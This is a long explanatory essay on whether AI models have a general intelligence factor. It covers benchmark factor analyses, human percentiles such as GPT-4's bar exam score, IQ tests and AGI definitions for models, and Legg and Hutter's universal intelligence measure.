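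The results do not support such a strong conclusion. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The new model predicted hidden tasks better than a rival method 12 times out of 19, but the average improvement was well within the range of chance.

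The assumed relation between scores and ability can change how many abilities there seem to be, which matters for the idea of a "real intelligence". Assuming a curve does not always change the result in the same direction. When Zhu applied a similar S-shaped transformation to the leaderboard scores, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Someone who thinks the relation is curved therefore cannot take the general factor from a linear analysis and account for the curve afterwards.

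Kearns checked more directly by removing the part of each score that model size predicts and correlating what was left. Krakauer and Zhu did the same with release date, since companies seldom publish the size of their newest models.

| Study | What the researcher removed | First factor or component before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | 62% | 49% |
| Krakauer | Release date | 90% | 77% |
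| Zhu | Release date | 75% | 60% |

The shares fell by similar amounts, although the first two rows give shares of total variance and Zhu's gives the share of common variance. Zhu's estimate is also very uncertain. The true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points, and counting each model once instead of once per reasoning setting gives an estimate of 24 points.

A large general factor remained each time. In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive after the adjustment, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In the law and coding example, the same adjustment would have removed the correlation entirely. Shared progress over time therefore accounts for only part of the general factor in AI models.

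The part that disappears may also not have been an error. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary correlates with arithmetic partly because older children are better at both. A psychologist who wants to compare children fairly will adjust for age, but a 15-year-old's advantage over a 5-year-old is still real. Zhu makes the same point about release dates. Newer models have better data and training methods, so adjusting for release date removes real improvement along with everything else that changed over time. If making a model larger increases its general ability, we should expect to see a factor that follows size.

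### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI's analysis describes two extreme explanations for the factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything.

In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each requires its own work. Developers pay for all of them because customers want a model that can write code, read contracts and solve equations. Similarly, a well-funded school may have both a good orchestra and a good swimming team. Learning the violin doesn't improve swimming, so a general factor calculated across schools would mostly measure their budgets.

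The two worlds can produce the same correlations. Both have a common cause, but in the contingent world that cause is the developer's money and effort, rather than something inside the model. There are also possibilities in between, similar to those psychologists have proposed for people. Different tasks may draw on some of the same small skills, as in Thomson's sampling theory, or learning one skill may make another easier to learn, as in mutualism.

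The history of AI has examples that resemble each extreme. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person and could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and soon outperformed many programs built for particular language tasks.

Epoch regards Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on models that can carry out long coding tasks, and those models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference seems to have lasted, since in Lee's 2026 comparison a Claude model was still ahead of OpenAI's on software engineering but not overall.

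This is good evidence against the pure deep world, in which developers could not give their models different strengths at all. It is much weaker evidence against a milder version. People have group factors as well as a general one, so a lawyer being bad at mental rotation is not evidence against g. The first component in Epoch's data was also far larger than the one that separated Claude from the other models.

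Another clue is that developers pay for large amounts of specialised training material, including practice environments for particular industries, which they would hardly need if any training improved everything. Epoch thinks this may be stronger evidence than Claudiness, but notes that such training might also carry over well to other tasks. A company could buy legal exercises because they improve legal work most, even if they also improve accounting a little.

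### Evidence that could separate them

Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task they could not have practised, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world a model's general score should be a poor guide, because nobody has invested in the skill. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders do not know what a model was trained on. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests where they do as well as expected, so the famous examples may give a misleading impression.

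Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three psychological tests of particular mental functions. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. In a spatial memory task, they search boxes for hidden tokens without looking twice in the same place. In the Wisconsin card test, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across the ten models tested on all three, a model's average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 ordinary benchmarks.

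That supports the deep reading, but one test did not fit the pattern. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, even though psychologists regard this kind of puzzle as one of the best measures of general ability in people. With only ten models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

The models' failures may also reflect poor vision rather than poor reasoning. In the spatial memory task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when also given a written description that added no new information. On Raven's matrices, people got about 81% correct with pictures and 44% with text, while the models generally did better with text.

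ARC-AGI-3 is another unusual test, in which models play unfamiliar games. Its scores rose steeply during 2026, but this could have happened in either world. In the deep world, the models' general ability would have risen to the level the games require. In the contingent world, developers would have seen their models fail a public test and trained them for that kind of problem.

A transfer experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could make two copies of a model, give one extra training in mathematics, and test both on mathematics, law, coding and spatial puzzles. If the training raises a single general ability, the trained copy should score higher on every benchmark, with the largest gains on those with the highest loadings on the general factor. If abilities are separate, only its mathematics scores should improve. Gains that shrank as tasks became less similar to mathematics would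 suggest that similar tasks share skills.

None of these factor studies ran such an experiment. They compared finished models, and developers change many things at once between models. Zhu's predictions of hidden benchmarks are not evidence of transfer either. If a company pays for both legal and mathematical training, its model's legal score will predict its mathematical score even when neither kind of training improves the other skill.

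The closest thing to evidence on transfer is Burnell and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning correlated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction. This does not fit the idea that all training raises or lowers a single ability. But the sample was only 29 models, including versions of GPT-3 with and without instruction tuning, and differences in the models' age and maker may explain the correlation. Users also hardly care about next-word prediction as a skill.

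It would also help to know whether training loss explains the general factor. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and developers reduce it by using larger models, more data and better methods. If models with the same loss had the same general score regardless of size or developer, loss would be a simple explanation for the factor. Size alone is not enough to explain it, since size correlated at 0.54 with Ilić and Gignac's general factor and most of the benefit came below about 10 billion parameters.

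In Burnell and colleagues' data, next-word prediction correlated at 0.43 with comprehension but at only 0.22 with reasoning, and the reasoning correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the view that all of a model's abilities come from better next-word prediction. But instruction tuning, which comes after the main training, worsens next-word prediction and may hide the relationship. A fair test would measure each model's next-word prediction before tuning and its benchmark scores afterwards.

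Even a perfect relationship with loss would not prove that models have one general ability. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, from chess commentary to tax law. A model could lower it by learning thousands of separate things, like the unrelated processes in Thomson's theory. Developers could then improve everything at once by lowering loss, even if the model had no single ability behind its scores.

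For now, the evidence best fits a mixture, with some of the general factor coming from transfer between skills and some from developers paying for every skill. The factor is too large for release dates and model size alone to explain, but developers have also given their models lasting strengths and weaknesses. The proportions of the mixture are unknown, and they affect what a general score can predict. Epoch expects models to keep improving broadly even in the contingent world, as long as developers can keep paying for it. But in that world, a skill that no benchmark measures and few customers want could lag far behind a model's general score.

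## What a human percentile means for a machine

A model's percentile on an exam is true only of the particular group of candidates it was compared with. The figure is easy to understand, and because it compares a model with people, it seems to avoid the question of whether models have a general ability. But readers tend to assume that a model that beat 90% of the candidates also has the other abilities that people with such a score usually have.

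### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulation of the bar exam, which most American law graduates take before they can practise. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where that figure came from. OpenAI had explained how it calculated most of its exam percentiles but gave no source for this one. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft, where the researchers who had run the simulated exam wrote that they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting.

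GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, but Illinois used to publish them for its own similar exam, held in February and July. On the February chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. However, many people sit the exam in February because they failed it in July. In 2021, 426 of the 710 February candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam, and repeaters score much lower on average.

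The table shows GPT-4's approximate percentile in four groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. He assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. About 62% of that curve lies below GPT-4's score and about 31% lies below 270, the most common pass mark. So about 69% of first-time candidates pass, and about 31% (62% minus 31%) pass with a lower score than GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore outscores about 45% (31/69) of those who pass.

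GPT-4's percentile drops by half from the first row to the last, though its answers are the same. Martínez said first-time candidates seemed the fairest comparison, or candidates who passed if the figure was meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. The researchers behind the simulated exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Each percentile can be right for its own group, but OpenAI did not say which group it used. It also described its exam percentiles as conservative, although its bar exam percentile was the highest of the four.

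Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part and got 75.6% accuracy, compared with the original researchers' 75.7%. He was less confident in the essay score because of problems with how the researchers had graded the essays.

### From an exam score to other abilities

The choice of comparison group matters more because most people want to know whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work, not only how it did in the exam. In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that a good bar exam result is a reasonable sign that a student will be a competent lawyer, because the understanding the student needs for the exam carries over to the job. But they think a model's result measures only its performance on the test.

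Suppose exam scores correlate at 0.5 with how well lawyers advise their clients. A lawyer who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam will be, on average, one standard deviation above average at giving advice. But the 0.5 comes from data on lawyers, who all grew up among other people and had to learn the law from a limited number of books. Among models, the correlation could be 0.8 or zero. Someone who uses the human figure for a model is assuming that humans and models have the same general ability, or at least that the same abilities correlate in both.

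GPT-4's other exam results in 2023 gave reason to doubt its bar exam score. Half of the bar exam is essays, and GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature.

Still, Riemer and Peter's conclusion is too strong. In Zhu's leaderboard data, a model's results on some benchmarks were a good guide to its results on others. A bar exam score probably helps predict how a model will do on other legal tasks, but researchers have to study models to estimate how much.

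Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare human tests for AI to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to establish measurement invariance before comparing people with models, as psychologists do before comparing generations. They also mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. The lawyers may not have known about GPT-4's exam result, but few people who pass the bar exam would invent cases, so a human percentile would not lead anyone to expect this fault.

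### Whether human tests work the same way in models

The clearest failures of invariance involve questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality test. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into five traits the way people's answers do.

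An average score can hide contradictory answers. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The tester reverses the second answer to 2, so the model's extraversion score is 3, close to the human average. For *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and higher scores sometimes went with the opposite behaviour.

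A human percentile on an ability test is some guide to a model's ability, but a better guide in some subjects than in others. Research reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that models often have trouble with the same questions as people, but the match varies widely between subjects and tests. In a Brazilian school exam with 1,031 questions, estimates from ten models made the questions look easier than they were for students.

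A test may not work the same way for models in two languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of translated questions with the English originals. After an adjustment for overall differences between the languages, 48% of translated questions in a school mathematics benchmark and 32% in a general knowledge benchmark were significantly easier or harder for models than the originals. The average shift in difficulty was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

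### IQ tests for language models

An IQ score is a percentile converted to another scale, so it depends on the same assumptions. The website TrackingAI regularly gives models two IQ tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a public test from Mensa Norway but 116 on one that TrackingAI had kept offline, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. On the bell curve, these scores are at the 99th and 86th percentiles. The public questions may have been in o3's training data, or the offline test may have been harder for it.

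Jaš (2025) found that models from the previous year often scored in the top tenth of the human range, while earlier models mostly scored near the average. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150 on the Mensa Norway test (CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*). Scores have risen steeply, but the public test alone cannot show how much of the rise comes from familiarity with the questions.

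Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted the Wechsler adult test for six models from 2023 and 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. GPT-4 Turbo got 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles. These average 112, at about the 79th percentile, but none of the three scores is close to that. A person who averaged 112 would usually have done moderately well on all three.

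Poor vision may explain part of models' low scores on visual puzzles, as in Haznitrama and colleagues' tests. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when given written descriptions instead of pictures.

The Wechsler test was too easy for the models in some areas and too hard in others, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote their own tests and compared models with one another. Number strings in the Wechsler test have at most nine digits, while those in the new tests have up to 1,600. Gemini 3.0 Flash still got full marks on all four memory tests.

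They suggest that the gap between language and vision may come from how the models are built. Their results make a permanent limit look less likely. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 46% of a set of algebra problems in words and 31% of an equivalent set in pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of each, though it was weaker at spotting what was missing from a picture, at 80%.

### Ten human abilities as a definition of AGI

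*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which is based on human testing, and gave each one 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
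|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

As of August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still lists only these two models, so the much stronger models released since have no official scores.

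GPT-5's 57% is a total of points from many tests, only some of which use human percentiles, so it does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. On Raven's matrices, a model gets no points if it scores below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. Improving from the 51st to the 89th percentile therefore earns nothing, nor does improving beyond the 90th.

The equal weights were chosen to favour breadth. Moderate changes to them make little difference. For example, if storing long-term memories counted double, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52%. The decision to add the scores matters more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scores zero on storing long-term memories.

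Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, but they also write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Scoring half the points does not necessarily mean that half the work is done. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough. Khoja, who worked on the AGI definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

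*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says an advantage of the definition is that psychologists had already settled on the abilities, so a developer cannot pass by choosing the ones its model is good at. It also points out that covering many areas is different from coping with unfamiliar situations.

The ten abilities come from studies of how people differ. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-factor model suggests that AI models may differ along other lines. This is a minor problem if the ten abilities are just a checklist of things an educated adult can do, but it is more serious when a model passes a test in a way that people cannot. Khoja and Hiscott give the example of a model that appears to have long-term memory because it can keep a very long conversation in its context window, but loses everything when a new session begins.

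### What percentiles do well

A percentile such as "better than 62% of first-time candidates" is easy to picture, while a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little without other models' scores. A percentile also needs no assumption about the curve that links scores to ability, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Human percentiles also let us compare models from different dates, as long as the test and the comparison group stay the same. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time bar candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd, a large improvement on the exam. Human norms change, as the Flynn effect shows, but slowly, while AI benchmarks can become too easy within a year or two.

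A percentile on one test may not hold on a similar test. Sühr and colleagues discuss evidence that when researchers recreate an image recognition benchmark, models' accuracy changes but their ranking mostly stays the same. They add that the ranking is stable only among models with the same training data. People and language models have learned from very different material, so a model that beats most people on one test could do much worse against them on a similar one.

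### Beyond the best human

A percentile cannot show how far a system is above the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the chess program Rybka had an Elo rating of 2902 in 2006, above Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the highest human rating. By 2020, the best program had reached 3558, while the human record was 2882. If those ratings are comparable, the Elo formula predicts that the program would score about 98% of the points in a match against the record holder. A percentile graph would not show the progress chess programs made after 2006.

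In August 2026, Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* tried to extend human comparisons in mathematics as far as possible. It counts how many of the roughly 4.1 million Americans born each year reach each level of school mathematics competitions, then converts the rarity of each level to an IQ scale.

| Level | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math IQ" | First AI to reach it |
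|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies for the AIME, a national exam | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | 2024 |
| Member of the International Mathematical Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | 2024 |
| Olympiad gold medal | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | 2025 |
| Perfect Olympiad score | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | 2026 |

The rarities depend on who enters and on the rules. Each country may send only six students to the Olympiad, so the second row would be the same if sixty Americans were equally good. Many people who might have won a medal with enough training never took up competitive mathematics. Even large errors in these rarities change the IQ figures little. If ten times as many Americans could win gold, the rarity would be 1 in 82,000 and the "Math IQ" would fall from 171 to 163. At the top of this scale, a few points correspond to a large difference in rarity, and rarity does not measure how much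 better one mathematician is than another.

The scale also stops at a perfect score, and the post acknowledges that the models' level could be higher than 177. It mentions that AI had recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. No mathematician had settled it, so that result can't be given a percentile among people.

The post also discusses a friend's idea for a test beyond the human range, in which an AI would have to write questions that human experts cannot answer but whose answers they can check. A commenter objected that such questions can be easy to write if you start from the answer. For example, a computer with no superhuman intelligence can scramble a password in a way that nobody can undo, then reveal the password.

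### How wide the human range is

Even below the ceiling, a percentile does not show how far a system is from the best human. As Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) explains, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with that between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that took decades to reach an ordinary person's level might pass Einstein's almost at once.

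Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts looked at how long machines took in practice to cross the human performance range. The first row below comes from her work on chess, the second from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and the last two from a summary by AI Impacts (2020).

| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
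| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, recognising images | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

The starting dates are rough. As *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out, researchers have tested some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when those programs passed beginners or average players.

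A percentile can be a misleading measure of how much improvement remains. A chess program that beats 99% of human players, for example, might be only halfway in rating from the average player to the best one. An average player has a rating of about 1500 and a professional about 2200. From 1957 to 2006, programs gained about 43 points a year on average. At that pace, a program would need 16 years to go from average to professional level and another 16 to pass the human record. It would pass nearly half of all players in the first 16 years, but only the small group of professionals in the next 16.

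Slate Star Codex found Grace's data convincing and considered several explanations for such a wide human range. Grace suggested that harmful mutations can make people's abilities vary a great deal even if the best brains are hard to improve on. Another explanation is that a program may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall results stay within the human range for years. Slate Star Codex also took seriously the possibility that human intelligence really varies enormously, even compared with the differences between species.

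Much of the range in human skill at these games comes from practice. The gap between a beginner and a champion is much larger than the one between two people who have both trained for years. Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the whole human range, but they covered the last part in about six months. No program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

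How long a machine takes to cross the human range also depends on how fast it is improving. Early chess programs relied on searching through possible moves, so they improved gradually as computers got faster. AI has improved much faster in competition mathematics. In Canary Institute's table, it took about two years to go from a level that 1 in 600 Americans reach to one that 1 in 8 million reach. The decades AI took in chess and Go are therefore a poor guide to how long a model will stay between the average human and the best in another field. The faster progress in mathematics does not show that the human range is narrower there than in chess, because the methods and funding were very different.

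## Whether all minds can be ordered on one scale of intelligence

Yudkowsky's comparison between a mouse, a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Einstein requires a single scale that includes all four. A general factor cannot provide that scale because it describes how the members of one group differ from one another. The human factor therefore covers Einstein but not a mouse. Researchers could pool the scores of people, mice and language models and compute a new factor, but that factor would depend on how many of each they included.

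### General factors in animals

Animals can't take verbal tests, so researchers watch how they solve problems, such as reaching food behind an obstacle or giving up a habit that has stopped working. The evidence for a general factor within a species is mixed. In studies of mice, Locurto and colleagues attributed 55 to 60% of the differences between individuals to a general factor. Herrmann and Call (2012) looked for chimpanzees that did consistently well and found separate clusters of abilities instead. When Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined results from many species, performance on different tasks correlated at only 0.18 on average, far less than people's scores on mental tests do.

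Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched about 4,000 papers on primates for reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others and extracting hidden food. Across 62 species, one component explained 47% of the variation in these behaviours and a few ecological measures, such as diet. A species that often used tools also tended to innovate and to learn from others. This is some support for ranking primates on one scale, but primates are close relatives with similar hands and eyes, so it does not show where a migrating bird or a chess program would rank.

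### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is the most ambitious proposal for a scale that covers every possible mind. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

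Nearly any game, exam or job fits this description, and the agent can be a person, a dog or a program because the definition ignores what happens inside it. An agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could calculate. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

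There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on the same principle. If a question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. People consider 10 correct because its rule is simpler.

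Suppose there are only two environments, a game with heavily biased coins and a maze. One agent, the guesser, is good at the coin game, and another, the planner, is good at the maze. If the shortest program for the coin game has 3 bits and the one for the maze has 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The guesser's score is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. The last column shows the result with the two lengths swapped.

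| | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score if coin game is simpler | Score if maze is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Planner | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

With all environments included, the formula gives sensible rankings for simple cases. An agent that acts at random scores very low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores badly, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and it can do nothing else. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher than either. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

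On this definition, scores can track intelligence linearly. If a tester drew environments at random in proportion to their weights, an agent's average reward would estimate its universal intelligence up to a fixed multiplier. But this works only because the definition equates intelligence with success on all possible tests, without requiring a "real intelligence" behind that success. An agent could score almost as high as the best possible one by looking up its first moves in an enormous table, the kind of stored skill that Chollet's definition tries to exclude.

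No program can calculate K for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot be used as a test. It remains influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes AI as developing along a continuum of machine intelligence that ends with the theoretically perfect agent.

### The choice of reference machine

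The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one word in some programming languages and many lines in others. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs whose lengths they count. The last two columns of the table, which rank the two agents in opposite orders, could come from two different reference machines.

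Any such machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the translator to any program. This difference is small when the complexity being measured is a million bits, but it can be huge in a weighted sum, where each extra bit halves the weight. A 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter examined what happens without that restriction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They started with AIXI, the theoretical agent that earns the highest possible score on a given reference machine. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to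 simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result.

AIXI fails in an environment where all reward depends on the first action. An agent that starts with the action AIXI would choose never gets any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action gets the maximum reward from then on. One can build a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and carries, say, 99% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

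The same trick can give any program, even one that never does anything, a score as close to the maximum as one likes. It works by choosing a machine that gives most of the weight to a world where all rewards end as soon as the agent departs from that program's behaviour. Leike and Hutter concluded that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter call the machines used in some of their results unnatural. They prove that some choices reverse the ranking, but not that sensible choices often do. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. And a difference of only two bits was enough to swap the coin game and the maze, so two quite ordinary machines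 could produce different rankings of agents with different strengths.

Researchers also disagree about whether simple environments deserve more weight at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter accept that the principle can fail. In one of their examples, a stranger gives a player a $10 note for each "yes" answer, then shoots the player for the thirteenth. They argue that "yes" is still the intelligent answer because the player could not have foreseen the shooting. That is a reasonable view of good decisions, but it does not establish how much weight each environment should have.

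### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, chooses a language model as the reference machine. Programs for this machine are ordinary descriptions, and a description is short if the model assigns its words high probability. For example, the series "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" can be continued by the program "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which is short for a model that has learned some geography. On a bare computer without that information, the program would have to contain a list of countries.

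The difficulty of a question is the length of the best description, given the part of the series already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to carry it out. The test also excludes series with two equally good answers. For example, after a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if each letter appears once more than the last, or d, if every letter after a appears twice.

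Hernández-Orallo gave such questions to twelve language models. Performance fell as calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities on this test correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difficulty estimates come from a fairly small model that could not solve the hardest questions. It can still estimate their difficulty because the question writer starts with the rule that the test-taker has to find.

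The test measures ability in bits, which Hernández-Orallo considers a ratio scale. Each additional bit means that a general search for the answer may take twice as long. The bit is a clear unit of search effort, but, as with the time horizon, someone still has to decide whether to define ability as the time itself or its logarithm.

Using a language model to measure simplicity also means that the scale cannot rank every possible mind. Whatever is easy to express in human language counts as simple, so a test-taker needs some human culture to do well. This is reasonable for comparing language models with one another or with people, but it would be of little use for assessing the intelligence of an octopus.

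### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the search for a single scale of intelligence. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many goals in many environments. But they think any way of listing all those goals and environments and weighing them against one another would be arbitrary. The "linear" models of intelligence they criticise are those that put all minds in a single line, whether or not the steps along it are equal.

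In a hypothetical example, a chatbot scores 0.9 on language tasks and 0.2 on physical ones, and a household robot scores 0.5 and 0.7. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Method | Chatbot | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average of language and physical tasks | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Average of reading, writing and physical tasks | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Language score multiplied by physical score | 0.18 | 0.35 |

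The robot leads in the first row. The chatbot leads in the second, with the same performance as before, because reading and writing now count as separate abilities. The third method penalises a severe weakness, which puts the robot well ahead. None of these methods is absurd. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure.

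People are a doubtful standard for deciding how much weight each ability should get. Language comes easily to us and abstract logic does not, so a test based on human strengths favours human-like minds. We also depend heavily on our surroundings, and most human plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that judging a language model by how it performs in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by our echolocation.

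Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and weaknesses in ways unfamiliar to us. An image classifier might recognise thousands of objects and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often take such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might seem just as ridiculous to a mind that isn't fooled by them. In their view, neither a single bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

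Part of their case relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different human skills are only weakly related, which fits poorly with the positive manifold. But their main argument does not depend on Gardner's view. Even if all human abilities correlated perfectly with each other, we would still need weights to compare people with minds whose abilities follow a different pattern.

### "No IQ for AI" and generality

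Some critics of AI forecasts also argue that there is no such thing as an IQ for AI. They point out that AI gained abilities in an order nobody expected. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and early chatbots could write an essay but not count the letters in a word. If AI had an IQ, these critics argue, we could have used it to predict what a better model could do.

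A general factor does not meet this standard even in people. Strong correlations between benchmarks do not predict the order in which new skills will appear. But the critics are right that a factor computed from models does not put those models on the same scale as people.

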